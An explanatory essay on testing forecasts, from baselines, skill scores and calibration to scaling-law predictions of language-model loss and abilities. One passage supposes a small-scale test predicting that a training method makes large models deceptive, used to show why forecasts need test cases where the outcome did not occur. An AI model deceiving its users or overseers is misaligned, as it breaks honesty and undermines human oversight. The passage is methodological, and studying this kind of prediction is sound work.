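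The forecaster should write down the forecast and the rule for judging it before anyone knows the outcome. Armstrong reports a comparison that ranked 11 forecasting methods by several measures of error. The median correlation between pairs of rankings was only 0.40, so forecasters who pick the measure afterwards can often find one that favours their preferred method.

People also tend to read evidence differently once they have taken a position. In 1991, Armstrong and a colleague asked business students how likely it was that a US Supreme Court nominee had lied under oath. Students who first said how they would vote on the nominee gave a median estimate of 45%, while those who estimated the probability first gave 92%. The gap is large, though the groups were small (17 and 46 students).

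The record of a forecast should include a range or a probability as well as a best guess. Suppose a developer forecasts a score of 60 and the model gets 66. If the stated range was 50 to 70, the forecast did about as well as the developer expected, but a range of 58 to 62 would mean the developer was overconfident.

### Choosing a baseline

Testing a forecast requires a baseline that it should outperform. Meteorologists usually compare their forecasts with either the long-term average or the most recent observation, according to Murphy's *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992). For a predicted picture of a missing child as an adult, the equivalents would be a typical adult face and the outdated photograph.

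Such simple forecasts can be hard to beat. Armstrong cites a study of 98 series of annual consumer product sales, in which a forecast of "no change" was as accurate as any of five other extrapolation methods. For AI, however, "no change" is often too easy to beat, because scores on most benchmarks have been rising. An elaborate model of AI progress should also have to beat a forecast that simply continues the recent rate of improvement.

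The comparison also has to be fair. Armstrong criticises one in which the researchers fitted their own model to 28 observations and the competing model to only two.

### Holding out the right cases

In a held-out test, the forecaster sets some cases aside, builds the rule from the rest, and checks it against the ones set aside. Many people choose these cases at random, which is fine for testing interpolation but gives little idea of how the rule will do further out, because most of the chosen cases fall between ones used to build the rule.

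In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and fitted two formulas that predict training loss. The widely used Chinchilla law adds a term for model size to a term for the amount of data, while their own Skaling law lets the two interact. They then compared the formulas' errors on runs chosen at random within the fitted range with their errors on runs that used about ten times the compute of the largest run in the original set.

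| Formula and runs used to fit it | Average error within the range | Average error far beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law, all fitting runs | 0.81% | 5.17% |
| Chinchilla law, cheap runs only | 2.19% | 14.63% |
| Skaling law, all fitting runs | 0.33% | 0.70% |
| Skaling law, cheap runs only | 0.33% | 1.15% |

With all the fitting runs, both formulas look accurate to within 1% inside the range, and their errors differ greatly only on the larger runs. That difference is uncertain because the figures in the last column come from just three large runs. On a second set of models, with seven large runs, the formulas had nearly equal errors of 2.46% and 2.31%.

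The rule that best fits the observed data can even be the wrong one. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, studied how an image classifier's error rate fell as it trained on more examples. Curves with quite different exponents matched the observed points almost equally well. The best-fitting exponent was −0.24, but an exponent of −0.40 best predicted performance on larger amounts of data. With ten times the data, the part of the error that more data can remove would fall by 42% under the first exponent and by 60% under the second.

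*Predict before you train* (2026) describes a particularly clean test of a scaling law for particle physics models. The researchers fitted the law to small models before training five larger ones, so they could not adjust it to match the larger models' results. The larger models used up to 113 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The predicted losses were wrong by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at worst.

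When the outcome is years away, a forecaster can backtest by forecasting from only the data available at some past date and comparing the result with what happened. Armstrong also describes forecasting backwards, from recent years to earlier ones. In two studies of industrial data, the errors were similar in both directions. But a backward test can't show whether a future invention will change the trend, which is often the main worry with AI.

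### The skill score

Once the outcomes are in, the forecaster can compare the forecast's error with the baseline's:

skill score = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that matches the baseline scores 0. A forecast worse than the baseline scores below 0, with no lower limit.

In the recognition experiment by Provenzano and colleagues, viewers chose the wrong person 39.6% of the time when shown age progressions made without the parents' photographs, compared with 15.8% when shown outdated photographs. The skill score is 1 − 39.6/15.8, or about −1.5, because the age progressions led to two and a half times as many errors as the photographs the artists had started from.

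The same images look useful when compared with guessing. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so their skill score is 1 − 39.6/50, or about 0.2. An extrapolation can therefore beat chance and still be worse than no extrapolation. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, warns that chance is usually not the best forecast to compare with. *Research Raises Questions About Age Progression Photographs of Missing Children* reports that in the early University of Arkansas experiments, people beat chance whether or not they had seen the age-progressed image. Their success was evidence of how well people recognise faces, but didn't show that the image had helped.

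Skill can also change differently from raw accuracy. Progressions from 5 to 20 produced more errors than those from 12 to 20, but source photographs taken at 5 were also harder to recognise. The averages that Provenzano and colleagues give imply that viewers got about 80% right with photographs taken at 5 and 88% with those taken at 12. The skill score for all progressions comes to about −1.4 over the fifteen-year gap and −1.9 over the eight-year gap, so the progressions did worse relative to the source photographs over the shorter gap, even though they were more accurate.

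A test's result depends on which errors it counts. In 1884, an American army sergeant named Finley forecast whether tornadoes would occur, and was right 917 times out of 934. As Armstrong points out, someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 920 times. Measured against that constant forecast, Finley's skill was about −0.2. But he predicted 11 of the 14 tornadoes, and the constant forecast would have missed them all, so overall accuracy was a poor measure for people who wanted to know when to take shelter.

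The skill score is unstable when there are few cases. If the baseline is wrong in 2 of 20 cases and the forecast is wrong in 3, the score is −0.5. If the forecast had been right in one more case, the score would have been zero.

### Scoring probabilities and ranges

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an analyst gives three AI models chances of 90%, 60% and 20% of passing a test, and only the first two pass. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.07. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

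A low Brier score is easy to get when the event is rare. If something happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who always says 1% scores about 0.01 without being able to tell one case from another. JWGFVR therefore also describes a skill score for probabilities, which is usually 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of someone who always states the long-run frequency.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested AI models as forecasters by giving them a report on a computer strategy game at turn 60 and asking for the probabilities of later events. Nine of the models had an average Brier score of 0.205 on questions about 30 turns ahead and 0.264 on questions about 210 turns ahead. At the longer distance, they would have done better on average by answering 50% every time.

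Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so it can't be judged from a single event. If a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 90% chance, about 18 should happen. If only 12 do, the forecaster is overconfident.

The equivalent check for ranges is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. About eight in ten outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 80% ranges. If only four of ten independent outcomes do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because accurate 80% ranges would contain four or fewer less than 1% of the time. Very wide ranges can pass this check without being useful, such as a range of 0 to 100 for a benchmark scored out of 100, so a forecaster should also report how wide the ranges are.

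Lee and colleagues describe a serious failure of coverage in an AI forecaster's predictions of how much money a civilisation in the game would have. Outcomes should have fallen below the forecaster's low estimate only 10% of the time, but for the most distant turns, about half of them did.

Ranges around a fitted curve are prone to the same problem because they usually depend on the formula being right. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent has a larger effect further from the fitted data. If the exponent is off by 0.02, the forecast of the part of the loss that compute can reduce is off by about 5% at ten times the compute and about 15% at a thousand times. A good statistical range allows for uncertainty about the exponent, but not for a new training method or a different mix of data, either of which could change the curve itself.

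### Telling the target from everyone else

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help. Suppose police eventually find 30% of long-term missing children. Someone who gives every child a 30% chance is calibrated, but can't tell the police which cases look more promising. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give different forecasts for cases that turn out differently.

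Measuring discrimination requires cases where the event happened and cases where it didn't. Finley forecast a tornado before 79% of the tornadoes that occurred, and on only 1.5% of the occasions when none did. That is good discrimination, even though always forecasting no tornado would have been more accurate overall.

An age-progressed face discriminates if it looks more like the real adult than like the foil. In ratings collected by Provenzano and colleagues, progressions from age 5 to 20 averaged 3.78 out of 7 for similarity to the real adult and 3.90 for similarity to the foil, so their moderate likeness to the real adult was no greater than their likeness to the foil. An image that looks equally like the missing person and someone else does not help the public tell the two apart.

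Provenzano and colleagues complain that most papers on face-recognition software count correct matches as successes and leave out the mismatches. A program that declared every pair of photographs a match would get a perfect score by that standard.

AI developers need foils too, meaning cases where the predicted outcome did not occur. Suppose a small-scale test predicts that a training method will make large models deceptive, and the large model does turn out to be deceptive. Before trusting the test, the developer should apply it to methods that produced honest models. If it predicts deception for those as well, its correct prediction is little evidence that the test works.

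### How many independent cases are enough

Two cases are independent if whatever made the forecast right or wrong in one does not affect whether it is right in the other. The study by Donato and colleagues had 105 viewers, enough to estimate how recognisable each of its two images was to within about 8 to 10 percentage points. But it tested only two predictions, and more viewers would not have increased that number.

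Asking one large AI model a thousand test questions measures its score precisely, but it tests only one forecast. Forecasts for several models may not be independent tests either. The predictions for the five particle-physics models in *Predict before you train* all relied on the same fitted law and the same kind of data, so a mistake in the law could have shifted all five together.

If the errors in n cases have a correlation of r with one another, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent cases as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r). Twenty models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent models, and adding more such models can never raise that number above two.

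Even independent successes prove less than people tend to assume. If a method fails at a rate f, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − f)^n. With a failure rate of 35%, seven straight successes would happen about 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, seven successes in seven trials rule out only failure rates above about 35%.

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
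|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

To show that the failure rate is below 5%, a forecaster needs 59 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to 93 trials.

Few extrapolations of large AI models will have 59 independent tests, so it helps to record the size of each error as well as whether the forecast passed. If a decision can tolerate errors of 5%, five forecasts that were each off by less than 1% are more reassuring than five known only to have been within 5%. This assumes that a method with small errors so far won't suddenly produce a large one.

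It is easier to get more test cases for faces. Provenzano and colleagues suggest that artists train by ageing photographs of people whose later appearance is on record but unknown to the artist. A collection of such photographs would also be a good test of the method.

### How a test can mislead

The most common mistake is to choose the formula after seeing the outcome. Armstrong demonstrated this by using a table of random numbers as data on "caribou chips" sales in 31 countries. He started with 30 possible predictors, kept the eight that fitted best, and dropped three awkward countries. The resulting model appeared to explain 85% of the variation in sales. Held-out cases protect against this mistake only if the forecaster uses them once. Someone who tries twenty formulas on the same held-out cases and reports the best has in effect used those cases for fitting.

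Reporting only successes makes a method look better than it is, which is one reason the best-known recoveries prove little about age progression. Luck alone can produce an impressive record: if a hundred forecasters each guess five yes-or-no outcomes, about three will get all five right. Listing every forecast in advance is the best protection. It also matters who keeps the list. Armstrong cites a study of 29 Israeli political polls in which the more independent pollsters were more accurate.

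Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date gets into the forecast. An analyst who backtests a method from 2022 already knows how AI developed, and may unintentionally favour formulas whose curves match what happened. Choosing only benchmarks that people still use today can also cause leakage. Language models are especially hard to backtest as forecasters, because their training data may include reports of what happened. Lee and colleagues avoided this by asking about the future of simulated games, which could not have been in any model's training data.

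Finally, an extrapolation that passes a test over a short gap may still fail over a long one. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, gives discrimination scores for forecasts of unusually low temperatures in Europe, on a scale where 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.859 for days 5 to 11 but 0.593 for days 19 to 32. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) shows a similar failure with scaling laws. The researchers fitted curves for two training methods to runs of up to 40 exaflops (an exaflop here is a billion billion operations). One method departed from its curve at around 300 exaflops and the other at around 1,000, so a test at 100 exaflops would have missed both failures.

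*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a scaling law by held-out runs "at the scale where decisions will actually be made". For the largest models, this requires paying for the run that the forecast was supposed to inform. The nearest substitute is to test the law over an equally large gap at smaller scales. A developer who has runs at up to 10²² operations and wants to forecast one at 10²⁴ can fit the law to runs below 10²⁰ and check its predictions for those at 10²². If the predictions are poor, the developer has good reason not to trust the larger forecast. Accurate predictions show that the law has held across one hundredfold increase, but the developer still has to judge whether anything will change during the next.

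## Predicting a larger model's training loss from smaller models

Training loss is one of the easiest things to forecast and check, but a correct forecast of loss doesn't guarantee that the model will have any particular ability. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell.

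### The formula and a worked example

Most forecasts use the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, made popular:

loss = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. D is the number of tokens of training text. Researchers estimate the other five numbers by fitting the formula to models they have already trained.

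The first term, e, is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because the next word can't always be predicted. Many words could follow "my favourite colour is", for example. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow. If α is 0.35, ten times as many parameters cut the size term by 55% but leave the data term unchanged, so a huge model trained on little text will still do badly.

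Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the five numbers from about 240 of Hoffmann's training runs. Their floor is 1.817, a is 482, b is 2,085, α is 0.348 and β is 0.366. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text, the formula gives

1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530.

Suppose a developer wants to forecast the loss of a model with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so this model needs 10,000 times the compute. The size term shrinks by a factor of 100^0.348, or about 5.0, and the data term by 100^0.366, or about 5.4. The forecast is

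1.817 + 0.072 + 0.066 = 1.955.

The model's perplexity would improve from 12.6 to 7.1. The floor makes up 93% of the predicted loss, so an error in the floor matters a lot.

### How small errors grow with distance

Hoffmann and colleagues had published their own estimates for the same formula, with a floor of 1.693, an α of 0.339 and a β of 0.285. The table compares forecasts from the two sets of estimates, all at 20 tokens of text per parameter.

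| Parameters | Compute relative to the first row | Hoffmann's estimates | Besiroglu's estimates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 2.531 | 2.530 | under 0.001 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 2.106 | 2.131 | 0.025 |
| 100 billion | 10,000 | 1.897 | 1.955 | 0.058 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.795 | 1.878 | 0.083 |

The two fits predict nearly the same loss for the 1-billion-parameter model. At 100 billion parameters, well beyond the largest models in the data, their predictions differ by a tenth of the total predicted improvement.

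An error in an exponent causes a larger percentage error in its term as the forecast extends to larger models, but the term itself shrinks. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of α at about 0.02. If α is wrong by that much and the formula is exactly right at 1 billion parameters, the forecast loss at 100 billion is off by only about 0.007.

An error in the floor doesn't shrink in this way. It is hard to notice near the data, because a lower floor with a slower decline gives almost the same curve, but it remains further out as the other two terms fade. The floors in the two fits differ by 0.124, and the last column of the table would approach that figure if the rows continued.

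Nobody can measure the floor directly, so researchers can only find a model with a very low loss and conclude that the floor is lower still. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the lowest loss on a collection of recent text was 0.334 per byte, and the fitted floor was 0.317. If the true floor were just 0.016 lower, the best model would have about twice as much room for improvement.

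The formula may also have the wrong shape. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that it fitted Hoffmann's runs well when they used all of them. When they fitted it only to low-compute runs and forecast runs with up to 50 times the compute, the forecasts were noticeably worse, and they got worse still as the gap grew. Their own formula also accounts for how much text the model processes between updates. It extrapolated better in their experiments, over gaps of up to a thousandfold, although the largest model had only 2 billion parameters.

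### The conflict over model size and data

Developers also use the formula to choose a model's size. With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the model's size means halving the data. The best N grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, that power is 0.5, and a developer with 100 times the compute should use 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data.

Hoffmann and colleagues recommended roughly this equal split, contradicting influential advice from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, whose results implied that model size should grow as compute to the power of 0.88. With 100 times the compute, a developer following that advice would train a model 58 times as large on only 1.7 times as much text. Developers who followed it trained their models on too little data.

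Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the conflict to method. They first reproduced the 0.88 result, then corrected the procedure step by step:

| Correction, added to those above it | Power of compute for the best model size |
|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's procedure) | 0.88 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.70 |
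| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Tune the training settings for each size | 0.52 |

All three problems distort small models the most. The last layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token, takes up a large share of a small model's computation, so leaving it out understates how much computation small models use. During warmup, the opening phase of training, developers gradually raise the size of the updates. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. A 10-million-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter would train on only 200 million tokens, so its training would end before the warmup did.

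Hoffmann's paper contained a mistake too. It used three methods to find the best split, and the third, which relied on the fitted formula, implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two implied about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed the mismatch and reconstructed the data from the position and colour of each point in a published chart. One of the paper's lead authors then confirmed the cause. The fitting software had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made them look small enough for the software to stop too early.

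The same fault made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had a few hundred. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a more precise reading of the same chart, which gave a range about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width.

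The advice to scale model size and training data equally still holds, because the other two methods and the corrected fit all support it. The published coefficients were less reliable, but other researchers had already used them. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a simpler formula, loss = aC^b + c, to smaller models trained by the same method, where C is training compute and c is the floor. It forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the large run began, without using any of that run's results. The loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. In the published chart, GPT-4's final loss is almost exactly on the curve.

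OpenAI says the smaller runs used "at most 10,000x less compute", which could mean that even the largest of them used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Elsewhere the report says the models behind its forecasts used at most a thousandth. Either way, the gap in compute is far wider than in most public tests.

OpenAI had a practical reason to make the forecast. A run of that size is too expensive to repeat with many different settings, so developers have to choose the settings based on small runs. A final loss well above the forecast would also suggest a problem in training.

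Outsiders can't check much of this. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute, training data and the details of its training method. It called the forecast highly accurate but gave no error figure or uncertainty range. It didn't disclose how thoroughly it had tuned the small models or how many formulas it had tried, and it published the forecast only after the forecast had succeeded. The result is good evidence that a developer who controls the whole training process can forecast a model's loss from far smaller models, but weak evidence about how often such forecasts succeed, since a company has little reason to publish one that fails.

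### Forecasts from very small models

Researchers outside the largest companies need to know how small a model can be and still help predict a larger one's loss. If data grows in step with model size, one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much computation as 64 runs with 134 million or about 65,000 with 4 million. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether models this small are enough for a forecast. They fitted the standard formula to models with about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million to make decisions about the method, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for the final test.

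Their main finding concerns hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. The researchers tried more than 800 random combinations of seven hyperparameters at each of the four small sizes, then examined what would have happened if they had tried fewer. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The last two columns of the table follow from these percentages.

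| Combinations tried per size | Resulting law | Chance that none comes within 0.1 of the best loss, 4 million parameters | Same chance, 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible | 72% | 27% |
| 16 | Not yet reliable | 27% | 0.5% |
| 64 | Clear, but extrapolates poorly | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 256 | Accurate | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With only four attempts, a researcher will probably miss the best settings for the smallest model but find reasonably good ones for the larger. The small model then looks worse than it should, so the curve falls too steeply. Coming within 0.1 isn't enough for an accurate law either. With thorough tuning, the formula's typical error on the 268-million-parameter models was about 0.004 bits per character.

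Lourie and colleagues found that other choices mattered less than the conflict between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results suggested. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Gradually lowering the learning rate at the end of each run reduced the squared error on the test models by 98%, but the law was recognisable even without this step.

### The statistical limits that remain

The successful test covered an eightfold increase in parameters, or roughly 64 times the compute. To test longer extrapolations, Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes because their estimates of the floor varied widely. Loss is still falling quickly at the small sizes, so the data contain little information about where it will level off.

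The researchers also calculated how an error in one measurement affects the forecast. They treated the floor as known, so the fit is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Their experiment used four model sizes, each double the last, to predict the loss of a model three doublings beyond the largest. In that setup, if the measured loss above the floor is 1% too high for the largest of the four, the forecast will be 1.6% too high. The same error for the smallest model tilts the line the other way and makes the forecast 1.1% too low. If the target is ten doublings beyond the largest model, these errors grow to 3.7% and 3.2%. Poor tuning can only raise a model's loss, and it affects the smallest models most, so it tends to make forecasts too optimistic.

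Uncertainty about the floor can even reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs that differ in where the model rescales its internal numbers to keep them stable. One, called pre-norm, did better at every size they explored. When they let each design have its own floor, the fitted curves crossed and the other design appeared to win at some larger size, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed a common floor. Both analyses used the same losses, so the different long-range predictions came from the assumption about the floor. The researchers advise relying on a fitted law mainly near the data it was fitted to.

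### Why surveys found such laws unreliable

These results seem to conflict with *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 of the papers described how they fitted their curves, only 19 came with analysis code, and most reported no meaningful check of the law. *(Mis)Fitting* also refitted laws to three collections of models. Leaving out models with more than about 100 million parameters greatly changed the recommended ratio of data to parameters. Even the fitting software's starting values could change the answer.

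Differences in tuning probably explain part of the conflict. Li and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at each size, while Lourie and colleagues searched over seven settings at once. If most researchers tune as little as Lourie and colleagues believe, scaling laws based on small models will usually be unreliable, even though better tuning could fix many of them.

The two groups were also estimating different things. Li and colleagues looked mainly at the best ratio of data to parameters. In the worked example, halving the 100-billion-parameter model and doubling its data quadruples the ratio but raises the predicted loss by only 0.005, so small errors in the losses can greatly change the estimated best ratio. A developer who only wants to forecast the loss at a chosen size and amount of data has a much easier task.

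The new results still come from one collection of educational web text and one family of model designs, and the largest model is tiny by commercial standards. They are good evidence that well-tuned small models follow a law, but they don't show that a law fitted at 34 million parameters would hold at 34 billion.

### What to ask about a loss forecast

The distance beyond the fitted range should be stated in compute, because parameter counts make it look shorter. No multiple is known to be safe. The standard formula's predictions were already getting worse at 50 times the compute on Hoffmann's runs, while OpenAI's predictions succeeded at 1,000 times or more. Before relying on a prediction, a developer should therefore have passed the equal-gap test described earlier, with the same training method and the same kind of data.

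Readers should also ask how many settings the developer tried at each small size, and whether the best loss was still improving when the search stopped. As a simple check, they can also split the small runs randomly into two halves and fit the formula to each. If the halves give forecasts of 1.90 and 1.96, a claimed uncertainty of 0.01 isn't credible.

The count of formulas tried should include other fitting choices, such as fixing the floor in advance or leaving out some runs. Lourie and colleagues dropped the two shortest training lengths because this improved their results at 67 and 134 million parameters. That was reasonable, since they had kept the 268-million-parameter models for a separate test. A developer without such a test should report the forecasts from every plausible version of the fit, so that readers can see how much they differ.

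Finally, a dated record from before the large run finished should show the forecast and which results the developer had already seen. OpenAI made its forecast after GPT-4's training had begun but used none of the run's partial results, so it still had to extrapolate across the full gap in compute between its smaller models and GPT-4. A developer who waits until the run is half finished and uses its loss so far has to extrapolate across only a twofold increase in compute.

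## Predicting a larger model's abilities from smaller models

Forecasters can predict a larger model's score on a task in two steps, first predicting its loss from its training compute and then its score from that loss. They can also fit a curve directly to the smaller models' compute and scores.

The two-step route is attractive because models with the same loss often do equally well on tasks, whatever their size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Plotted against loss, the scores for all sizes fell largely on the same curves. A small model trained for a long time performed like a larger one stopped early, as long as their losses matched. But the training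 data must stay the same, because changing it breaks the link between loss and ability, as Lourie and colleagues warn in their work on small-scale experiments.

### How errors add up over two steps

For the second step, forecasters often use an S-shaped curve, because a score can't rise above 100% and rarely falls far below chance. Take an invented test with four answer options, on which a model's score is

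score = 25% + 75% ÷ (1 + e^(10 × (loss − m))).

Here m is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between guessing and perfect. Suppose the true value of m is 1.92 and the large model's loss turns out to be 1.955, the figure Besiroglu's estimates gave for a model with 100 billion parameters. The large model would then score 56%. A forecaster using Hoffmann's estimates would have expected a loss of 1.897, and might also have set m slightly too high.

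| Error in the forecast | Predicted loss | Value of m used | Predicted score | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.955 | 1.92 | 56% | 0 points |
| Loss only | 1.897 | 1.92 | 67% | 11 points |
| Curve only | 1.955 | 1.95 | 62% | 6 points |
| Both | 1.897 | 1.95 | 72% | 16 points |

The loss forecast is only 3% too low, but it causes an 11-point miss because the curve is steep at that point. The two errors would partly cancel if they were in opposite directions, but a forecaster can't know in advance whether they will be.

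The second step, predicting score from loss, can produce large errors by itself. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) isolated this step by giving S-shaped curves the true loss at each later stage of training. Across 66 tasks, the predictions were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average. Many of the errors came from models whose training data and design differed from those of the models used to fit the curves. Errors on these models were about four times as large as on repeat runs of familiar ones.

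### When every small model is guessing

If all the small models score at chance, their scores can't be used to fit the curve. Suppose the best small model in the invented example has a loss of 2.53. It would score 25.2% if m is 1.92 and 25.0% if m is 1.75. On a test with 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a score by 1.4 points, so we can't tell from the small models' scores which curve is right. Yet the two curves predict scores of 56% and 34% for the large model.

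On some tests, models score near chance until they are large enough or have trained for long enough, and then improve. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* gives the example of multi-digit addition, on which GPT-3 models scored roughly at chance from 100 million parameters up to 13 billion, where performance jumped. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all 28 stayed near chance on four of the 12 tasks (two exams and two sets of maths word problems). Performance on those four tasks rose in longer training runs, once the loss fell below about 2.2, but a researcher who had only the 28 models could not have predicted this.

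A flat curve can also lead people to give up on an ability too early. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but was trained with about eight times the compute, later scored above chance.

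### The re-analysis of 46 tasks

Forecasts can fail for reasons other than chance-level scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues reexamined results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. For each task, Lourie and colleagues plotted the score against validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. They counted a task as predictable if the points fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential.

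Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met that standard. On some of the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, or stayed flat before rising sharply. Some had no trend, or one hidden by noise. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the shape of the plots and gave no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so another analyst might classify a few differently. At least six more tasks would have to be classified as predictable to make a majority.

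Researchers who compare models trained on different text need to measure loss on a common validation text, and the choice of that text can reverse their conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups followed the same curve when C4 was the validation text, but the C4 models appeared much better at any given loss when the validation text was computer code. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, the RedPajama models appeared better with C4 as the validation text but worse with code. This is probably because RedPajama contains far more code, so models trained on it predict code well without being any better at conversation.

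Details of the test also matter. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of another project that shared ten of the tasks. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in the other project's. Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other project's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, but a trend appeared across Gadre's wider range. The researchers left one shared test out of the analysis because a version of the testing software had the wrong answers marked as correct.

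So at least some of the irregularity comes from how people run the tests. Lourie and colleagues accept this. They describe the forecasts as unreliable under current practice and expect that better methods might help.

### Direct forecasts from compute

The best evidence for the direct route comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 well-known benchmarks. They propose the formula

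−log(score) = A ÷ C^α,

where C is training compute and A and α are numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

Suppose a model scores 50% and another with ten times the compute scores 60%. The left side of the formula falls from 0.693 to 0.511, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 0.74. A further tenfold increase would bring it to 0.376, which corresponds to a score of 69%.

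Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a benchmark of school maths problems. In the invented example, the formula predicts a score of 67% for a model with 6.7 times the second model's compute. If the model did score 67%, a no-change forecast of 60% would be off by about 7 points, so a forecast with a 2-point error would have a skill score of about 0.7.

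The direct formula also predicted better than the two-step route, whose average errors were about three times as large. On one science benchmark, a two-step curve fitted the small models better than one of the direct formulas did, but extrapolated worse.

Before fitting the formula, the researchers dropped any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are too noisy. That is sensible, but it means the formula was never tested on predicting an ability that the small models lacked. The formula assumes that unlimited compute would bring a perfect score, which isn't possible on benchmarks with mislabelled questions, although the paper offers a version with a lower ceiling. The forecasts also had no calibrated ranges.

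### How both results can be right

Krajewski and colleagues varied the size of the models and the amount of data but kept almost everything else constant, including the training method and, for the main experiments, the mixture of web text, code and maths. When they trained on C4 alone, the models stayed at chance on code and maths at every amount of compute they tried. A forecaster who used curves from the models trained on the mixture to predict how the C4 models would do on code and maths would have been badly wrong.

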